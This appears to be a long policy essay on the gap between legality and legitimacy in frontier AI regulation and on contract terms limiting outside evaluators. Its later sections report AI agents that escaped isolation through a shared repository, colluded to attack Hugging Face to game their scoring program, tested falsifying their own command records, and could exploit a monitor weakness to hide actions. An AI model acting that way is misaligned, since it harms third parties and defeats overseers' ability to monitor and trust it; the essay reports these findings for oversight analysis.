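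When oversight is voluntary, the developer also controls the terms, including publication clauses such as OpenAI's. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, so they will no longer be able to claim credit there for choosing to have one.

### The right to lobby

Some of the conduct that critics dislike is political, and developers can defend it by citing legal protections as well as the absence of a rule against it. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case that antitrust law did not forbid railroads from campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. American courts also tolerate much of what such campaigns achieve. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes how the Supreme Court came to treat capture by private interests as a normal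 part of democracy and has restricted laws that limit political spending.

Lobbying can also improve a law. Developers know things about their systems that legislators do not, and a rule written without their input may be unworkable. Safety groups lobby too, and few people consider it illegitimate for them to ask for stricter rules.

Still, a constitutional right to lobby only limits what the government may forbid, and does not make a company's claims true or the resulting law good. Lobbying can also weaken the argument from fair notice. Defenders tell critics who want more from a developer to change the law, but that answer is much less convincing if the developer is using its money and expertise to keep the law as it is. A company that helped to draft a gap in a statute is also hard to believe if it says it did not know what the statute was for.

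## Why regulatory theory separates legality from legitimacy

Scholars who study how regulation works in practice tend to think the gap between what is legal and what people accept as legitimate comes from how officials write, interpret and enforce rules, as well as from how companies respond. Their view differs from that of critics, who blame developers for using gaps in the law, and from that of the developers' defenders, who blame legislatures for leaving those gaps. If the scholars are right, shaming one company will achieve little, because the next one will find the same gap in the rule.

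Like companies, public officials and individuals use such gaps. *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt, 2017) describes police officers who follow the *Miranda* rules on questioning suspects while working around the rules' purpose, and people facing deportation who obstruct the process with frivolous claims.

### Creative compliance

In a 1991 article, *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan traced much of the problem to formalism, the practice of writing precise rules, reading them literally and judging a transaction by its legal form rather than its economic effect. Formalism makes the law predictable, but it also lets a company see exactly what it has to change to escape a rule. McBarnet and Whelan called the result creative compliance, or arranging one's affairs to meet a rule's words but not its aim.

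Their main example was off-balance-sheet finance, which keeps a company's debt out of its main accounts. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes one version, the "orphan subsidiary", which was common in Britain in the 1980s. The Companies Act 1985 required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its group accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. A would take exactly half the shares, give its bank the other half, and let each side appoint half the directors, so B met neither test. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A still controlled the board's decisions.

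Suppose, for example, that A has £100 million of equity and £100 million of debt, and its lenders can demand their money back if its debt exceeds 1.5 times its equity. B then borrows another £100 million. If A included B in its accounts, the ratio would rise to about 2 and the lenders could act. If A left B out, the ratio would stay at 1 and the lenders would see no reason to worry.

Parliament broadened the definition in 1989 to cover companies that the parent actually controlled. Companies responded by setting up 50-50 joint ventures and claiming that neither partner controlled them.

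McBarnet thinks creative compliance requires both a law that leaves room for argument and people who treat that law as material to work on. She therefore holds companies responsible, but her history shows that officials helped them. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including in their accounts a company they had not fully acquired, though the directors argued that they already controlled it. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies must follow the specific legal definitions. Companies that used orphan subsidiaries could later cite both the case and the statement to argue that the law obliged them to leave the debt out of their accounts.

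British regulators then tried broad principles. The Accounting Standards Board took nine years and four drafts to issue a standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies wanted to know how it would apply, so the board added detailed examples, which some companies treated as new rules. A separate enforcement panel could reject accounts that followed every rule but did not give a "true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used that power against creative compliance. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian", and McBarnet notes that losing in court could have encouraged more avoidance.

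McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, found the same habits in banking. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, required banks to hold capital that could absorb losses, and the safest capital had to be permanent. Within a year, one bank had issued shares that were permanent on paper but that it could redeem after five years. After Enron collapsed, American regulators tightened the rules on off-balance-sheet vehicles. Researchers at another bank then looked for what they called the "holy grail", a way to measure each party's stake that would not closely match its real risks.

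McBarnet draws on some 25 years of interviews with lawyers, bankers, accountants and regulators. Interviews are good evidence of how these people think about rules, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is. *Off-Balance Sheet Financing*, an Australian law journal article, points out that evidence of successful concealment is unavailable by definition. Anyone trying to count how often AI developers conceal risks would have the same difficulty.

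AI already provides an example, though its legal status is less clear. Many privacy laws apply only to data that can identify someone. In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) discuss a deal in which Google and Mastercard combined user data with a cryptographic technique that hides each company's records from the other. They accept that such techniques can work as promised, but object that companies can use them to learn more about people while claiming that privacy law doesn't apply. The scope of those laws is contested, however, and McBarnet herself says that nobody can know whether a scheme is "perfectly legal" until a court has ruled. The case therefore illustrates the strategy but doesn't show that it was lawful.

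If McBarnet is right, frontier developers will write their safety documents to fit the statutory headings and will use any official guidance as a template. Her remedy is a principle that overrides literal compliance, backed by regulators who are willing to use it and companies that accept some responsibility for a law's purpose. One of her models is the set of agreements that American prosecutors made with several banks involved in Enron's schemes. These required senior executives to review complex deals and barred the banks from any deal meant to give a misleading picture of a client's finances, even if it was technically legal. California's SB 53 already forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Enron agreements went further by requiring senior executives to look for misleading deals before they went ahead.

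### Laws that cannot cover everything

A gap between legality and legitimacy sometimes opens without anyone trying to create one. In *Incomplete Law*, Pistor and Xu (2003) call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every harmful act in advance. They argue that no general law can do this, because it has to apply to many people over a long time, and nobody can foresee every case. The problem is worse where technology changes quickly.

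A law can be incomplete because it lists particular acts and misses some, or because it describes a harm so broadly that people cannot tell which acts it covers. German theft law had the first problem in the late nineteenth century. When people connected their homes to power lines without paying, the country's highest court acquitted them, because the law defined theft as taking a "thing" and the court did not think electricity was one. Stretching the definition would have meant punishing people without a law, so the legislature had to add a new offence.

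SB 53 has a similar gap, because its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, at least as Goyal and colleagues read it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned the breach around the definition.

Someone therefore needs the power to interpret a law, adapt it and extend it to new cases. In *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, Pistor and Xu (2002) call this residual lawmaking power. Legislatures can use it, but they usually take years. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, which mostly happens after the harm. Pistor and Xu use the term "deterrence failure" for the loss to society when a legal system cannot deter harmful acts. Regulators can do better than legislatures or courts because they can investigate on their own initiative and change the rules as they learn.

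The early stock market shows why this matters. English courts were reluctant to hold company directors liable for misleading investors through ordinary carelessness, and Parliament had to impose that liability in 1890. By then, people in the market were finding new ways to cheat faster than the courts or Parliament could respond. Stock exchanges themselves began to require disclosure and monitor companies, and public regulators came later.

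The theory predicts that even well-drafted AI statutes will develop gaps, which will widen unless someone can update the rules quickly. The European Commission can partly do this by adjusting the AI Act's computing threshold and designating individual models as posing systemic risk. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of the models and developers covered, so the legislature has to make any changes.

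However, the theory doesn't support giving an AI regulator unlimited discretion. Pistor and Xu prefer regulators to courts when officials can describe harmful acts in standard terms and those acts could badly affect outsiders. They contrast this with directors' duties to shareholders, which American legislatures have largely left to courts because breaches vary so much and mostly hurt the company's own shareholders. Harmful acts in frontier AI development could badly affect outsiders, but officials can only partly describe them in standard terms. A regulator could easily set a minimum testing period but would find it much harder to write a standard definition of adequate testing. If that question were left to a court, however, the court might consider it only after a serious accident. *Law Enforcement Under Incomplete Law* also warns that acting in advance is expensive and that regulators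 may stop something beneficial by mistake.

### When the law adopts industry's answer

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when organisations decide for themselves what a vague law requires of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers could show that they had complied. Employers introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* (2011) that people inside organisations came to see these structures as signs of compliance, and that judges eventually did too. They call this process legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

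In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court adopted part of this thinking in the law on harassment by supervisors. An employer can now avoid liability in some cases if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. A complaints procedure can therefore help an employer win in court even if staff don't trust it enough to use it.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of compliance structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, without examining whether they worked. The study can't establish that the structures changed the judges' minds, because a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited its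 policies to justify the decision. In either case, the judge accepted the policies as evidence without checking whether they were effective.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Anthropic published one of the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023 as a voluntary promise, and two years later SB 53 required every large developer to have one. Each developer still chooses most of its framework's commitments, and the Illinois auditors will mainly check whether it has kept them. In Europe, companies can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act until formal standards exist, and the Commission's AI Office may invite those companies to help draft the code.

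A good defence of this arrangement is that developers may have invented something useful. Legal endogeneity becomes a problem when officials treat the existence of a framework as proof that the model is safe. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI companies will learn to satisfy formal requirements while the harm moves elsewhere, but it offers no data. No court has yet ruled on whether a framework under SB 53 was good enough, so the claim remains a prediction.

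The remedy is to ask for evidence that the structure works. For example, a regulator could ask a developer whether its framework had ever delayed a release, and what happened when staff and managers disagreed about a test result. The answers would be more informative than another check that the framework has all the required headings.

### Who has to find it acceptable

People can agree on what the law requires and still disagree about whether a developer has behaved acceptably. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper or desirable by the standards of some social group. He distinguishes three types by why people accept the organisation. Legitimacy is pragmatic when the organisation serves their interests, moral when they judge that it is doing the right thing, and cognitive when they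 find it understandable or take it for granted.

A developer's system card could have all three kinds of legitimacy. Business customers may accept it because it helps them satisfy their own lawyers. A safety researcher may approve if it gives an honest account of the tests. Everyone else may accept it because they see every major developer publish one and assume that safety reporting looks like this.

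A developer can answer the charge that its lawful conduct undermines oversight only by showing that the conduct has moral legitimacy. Happy customers and rivals with similar practices don't show that its evaluators had enough time. If short tests become normal, people may stop asking whether they are long enough, which is how the judges Edelman studied came to accept grievance procedures. Suchman's definition of legitimacy also concerns how people perceive an organisation, and their perceptions can be wrong.

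Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, extended this work to regulators in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008). In a polycentric regime, several public and private bodies share the work of regulating. Black argues that these bodies need acceptance from different groups, which may want incompatible things, so an action that pleases one group may lose the support of another. The bodies also try to shape what those groups expect of them.

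SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's Astra model, works in such a regime. It needs developers to trust it with unreleased models and the public to believe it is independent. If it accepted strict limits on what it could publish, it might keep its access but lose some credibility. The AI Office likewise needs companies to cooperate with its code and campaigners to believe that the companies did not write it. Black's theory predicts that developers will favour outside scrutiny that reassures investors and officials with the least burden on themselves. The theory offers no simple cure, because making a regulator more accountable to one group can make it less responsive to another. Evaluators could at least publish the terms they accepted, so that readers can judge whose demands took priority.

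### Whether to give regulators more power

The four theories suggest different remedies for the same problem.

| Theory | Cause of the gap | Prediction for AI developers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative compliance | Literal rules, and companies that treat them as material to work on | They will meet definitions and headings while disclosing little | Principles that override literal compliance, and executives who answer for misleading effects |
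| Incomplete law | Nobody can foresee every harmful act | New kinds of incident will fall outside the statutes | A regulator that can update the rules and investigate unprompted |
| Legal endogeneity | Officials adopt the industry's own view of compliance | Their frameworks will become the accepted proof of safety | Evidence that the frameworks work |
| Competing audiences | Regulators and companies need approval from groups that want different things | They will favour scrutiny that reassures powerful groups cheaply | Openness about the terms of scrutiny and who set them |

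Pistor and Xu want regulators to have more power to fill gaps in the law, but Edelman's work suggests that officials may fill those gaps with the industry's own ideas. Pistor and Xu avoid this problem by assuming that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to maximise social welfare. They recognise that regulatory capture matters, but treat it as secondary and argue that abolishing a captured regulator would only bring back the weak enforcement that led to its creation.

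They are probably right about abolition. But because of the assumption, their theory cannot show whether an actual AI regulator would use its powers well. Even officials who aren't corrupt may adopt the industry's view, because they take their idea of good practice from the companies that know most about the subject. AI regulators are especially exposed to this because developers hold most of the evidence. McBarnet's history of the British accounting panel suggests another danger, that a regulator with broad powers will be too cautious to use them.

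This seems a better argument for giving regulators independent sources of information than for keeping them weak. The European Commission's power to test models, for example, lets it check whether a safety framework describes what the model does. An office that only receives frameworks can't check this, and if it also had the power to write detailed rules, it might turn the industry's existing practices into binding law.

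### Whether a law has a purpose to defeat

Many lawyers doubt the argument's assumption that a law has a purpose, or "spirit", that people can identify. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and the final text is often a compromise between people who wanted opposite things. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this point in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. If he is right, a critic who accuses a developer of defeating the law's purpose may be describing the law the critic would have preferred.

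Rubin, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, thinks it goes too far to say that even a public-spirited lawyer must follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. He sees law as mostly a matter of language, which lawyers can generally treat as decisive, although there are limits to how creatively they may interpret it. McBarnet concedes that people do not always agree on whether a practice complies with a law's spirit. She quotes a British regulator who wondered whether one kind of bank capital was "admirable alchemy or invidious innovation".

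People can also excuse breaking a law by appealing to its supposed spirit. Meers (2023), in *Complying with the spirit of the law*, reports that participants who thought they had broken the strict wording of Covid lockdown rules still said they had kept to the rules' purpose. A developer that missed an incident-reporting deadline could likewise claim that it had respected the law's aim by fixing the problem first.

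The EU's AI Act is a good test of the objection because its opening article sets several aims, including supporting innovation, improving the EU's internal market, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a developer removes technical details from a document before publishing it. The omission may protect an invention and make the model harder to attack, but it also leaves outsiders with less information about the risks. Asking only whether the omission serves the Act's purpose therefore gives no clear answer.

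The purpose of a particular duty is often much clearer. The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office plainly exists so that officials can understand what happened and respond. A developer could bury one serious incident among a thousand trivial reports, much as Hutt's deportees clogged the immigration system, and still claim to have reported everything. But officials would be unlikely to find the important report in time, and the extra paperwork would do nothing for innovation. Because this serves none of the Act's aims, we don't need to rank them to see what is wrong with it.

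It also helps to ask what the developer changed. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* observes that when people respond to a law by doing something else, the law may have deterred them. It has failed if the new activity is as objectionable as the old one. A developer that removes a dangerous capability to avoid a safety duty has done roughly what legislators wanted. If it keeps the capability and changes only the paperwork, it has done what companies did when they used orphan subsidiaries to keep the same debt and control but leave them out of the accounts.

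A law's purpose is therefore clear enough to judge that conduct defeats it when a specific duty serves an identifiable function, the conduct prevents the duty from serving that function, and none of the law's other aims explains the conduct. The companies involved often know when this is happening. McBarnet reports that bankers and their lawyers described their own schemes as "bullish" or "sailing close to the wind", and were sometimes surprised when regulators accepted them.

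This test leaves many disputes unresolved, including how much a developer may redact when secrecy and safety are both reasonable concerns. It also doesn't apply to SecureBio's four days with Astra, because no American statute governs how long tests must last, so OpenAI had no such duty to defeat. Critics can still call four days unacceptable, but they have to base that judgement on what evaluators need to do their job.

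## Whether contract terms limit what outside evaluators can find and publish

SecureBio had four days with Astra, and whether that was enough depends on what an evaluator can do in that time. Critics can judge a developer's other terms the same way, including what the evaluator may see and publish and who pays. Companies of every kind use contract clauses to restrict what contractors do with their secrets. These clauses are generally lawful, though nobody is publicly known to have tested an AI evaluator's contract in court.

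### What evaluators see, and for how long

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how deeply evaluators can examine a model, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they get. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access opens all of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. From these they build three access levels:

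| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's three standards, which are best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a company can meet the best practice standard with AL1, the shallowest access on their scale.

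The researchers also found that evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. This range comes from public reports and earlier research, so it doesn't show how common each arrangement is. In one of their examples, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a London group that studies deceptive AI, each had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

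Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that went wrong. If a model fails a virology test because the testing software cut its answers short, an evaluator with four days might record the failure as a sign of safety, while one with four weeks would have a better chance of spotting the fault. Extra time can also protect the developer, since a rushed test may overstate a danger. But longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with a release date.

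Some evaluators get much more access than a chat interface provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

A developer can also limit what it asks outside evaluators to assess. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked METR, a nonprofit that tests how far AI systems can act on their own, to review the method. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not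 assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for a review instead of an independent test, because few outsiders have the infrastructure for such experiments. The 14-day limit is harder to defend. If a proper answer needed three months of work, saying so would have been the most important thing a reviewer could tell OpenAI, but the guidelines did not allow it.

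### Who pays

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. METR is one that declines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that METR accepts free use of the companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. It also needs developers to invite it back. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators admit they were aware that their work might discourage companies from letting outsiders in after serious incidents,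 and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Before OpenAI hired Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, as an assessor, it reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to the report relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator whose client might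 buy it has more to lose from a damning report than METR does.

### What OpenAI's clauses could hold back

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt lets evaluators use their results for noncommercial research and publication if they don't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must approve the work in writing before the evaluator publishes or discloses it. Another excerpt defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

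These definitions cover some of the most valuable results an evaluator can get. OpenAI often provides early snapshots of a model. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it had done so for o3 (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Under the contract, a snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the evaluator plans to publish, and everything the evaluator discovered by using it is then confidential. If an early snapshot lied to its testers and the released version did not, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to describe the lying even after the launch.

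The same applies to versions without safeguards, which give the best evidence of how much harm a model can do. A model that OpenAI kept for its own use and never released would stay non-public permanently.

A weak audit can give false reassurance, and confidential contract terms can add to it, because the evaluator may be unable to disclose that it had four days for its evaluation or agreed not to examine some risk. OpenAI has not always required this confidentiality, since SecureBio was able to disclose that it had four days.

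A third excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets, exempts academic work based on the public version of a model, and allows disclosures that the law requires. It uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from another type of agreement. None of the excerpts gives OpenAI a deadline to answer, limits its reasons for refusing, or makes an exception for an evaluator that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative. The full contracts may include such terms. A court might also refuse to enforce the clauses against someone who reported a serious danger, but that is untested.

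OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Protecting confidential information is a good reason for OpenAI to have some power to redact. But it doesn't need the power to approve publications in order to check facts, because it could send corrections and publish a reply if the evaluator ignored them.

### How OpenAI has used its powers

The changes that evaluators have disclosed are mostly small. METR made 17 recommendations about gpt-oss and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other. That one asked for clear criteria for when a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

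METR had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval and disclosed one material edit. Its draft discussion of the criteria for "High" had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR says that neither this edit nor the review process for its GPT-5 report changed its conclusions.

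There is no reason to doubt this, and the published review still criticises OpenAI on this point. But the edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully met, and readers couldn't see how the company's account had changed between drafts. OpenAI's silence about the criteria probably matters more. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not share them, so METR couldn't check whether the model had stayed below them.

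These cases can't show how often OpenAI blocks a finding, because an evaluator refused permission to publish would have no report in which to mention the refusal. If the contract's terms were also secret, the evaluator might be unable to complain.

A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows a larger gap between what evaluators found and what they could publish. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October,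 more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own.

Keeping the details private made sense while anyone, including OpenAI's agents, might have exploited the weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The ban on disclosing redactions had much less to do with security, since evaluators can usually say that something is missing without revealing what it is.

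In another arrangement, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then published an assessment of the redactions, covering their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. This lets a company keep sensitive information private while an outside evaluator checks whether the redactions are justified.

### What the Hugging Face investigation revealed

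The best evidence of what wider access can reveal comes from METR's investigation of the July 2026 breach, which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so nobody could have reconstructed the attack by testing OpenAI's public products. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

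OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 joined this message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had received impossible hacking tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Its evidence included the agents' private reasoning, which showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

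The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others. These were small tests and easy to spot, but the finding is relevant to every later investigation because auditors depend on such transcripts.

The original plan allowed only two days on site, at the end of July. In its first report, METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited the team back for two days in early August. METR noted in its second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set during a third visit in mid-August. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they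 might have published that mistake along with conclusions drawn from partial data. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but it could lawfully have refused.

Six days was still too little time for people to read everything, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The team's agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR could not rule out that they had lied.

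The agreed scope also excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but nothing from METR about whether those plans would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

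OpenAI restricted publication less than its 2025 clauses would have allowed. It agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. It let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Protecting a trade secret may require deleting a number, but it rarely requires changing a report's tone, and readers can't tell how much milder these changes made the report.

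California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may therefore decide whether OpenAI ran its systems unlawfully, but the suit, as ITPro describes it, does not concern the terms on which the company gives evaluators access.

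### Employee-level access, as promised and as agreed

After the breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access", and his company said assessors should have editorial independence.

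Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Redaction is a narrower power than the written approval in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, so its position had presumably softened.

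Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

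Anthropic does not give every outside evaluator these rights. It is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving the organization more rights.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, based on statements by the companies and assessors and on press reports.

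| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Access close to that of risk staff; no veto; METR can contest redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; staff chosen by OpenAI |
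| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second study of monitoring is provisional | METR sets its priorities within that run and the agreed access; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

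Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

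A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the system's logs, it can publish it. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

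The rule has some merit, because a single employee can be mistaken, whereas in an attestation the company itself vouches for a fact. OpenAI might also breach California's SB 53 if it made a misleading attestation about catastrophic risk. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI decides both which records Apollo can see and whether to confirm what the withheld records show.

Apollo can suggest people to interview, but if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Staff may already be wary, since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

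Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but its main factual points match the assessors' announcements.

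OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, although TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

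He is right, judging by the published terms. An employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. It can also plausibly claim to have met its commitment under the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say how to conduct it.

METR offers the most useful comparison, because it got broad access at Anthropic but access to only a single training run at OpenAI, with the same considerable safeguards at both. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. OpenAI may have secrets that are harder to separate from the evidence METR needs. But Anthropic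 competes in the same market and has as much reason to fear leaks, so the existence of trade secrets doesn't by itself justify OpenAI's narrower terms.

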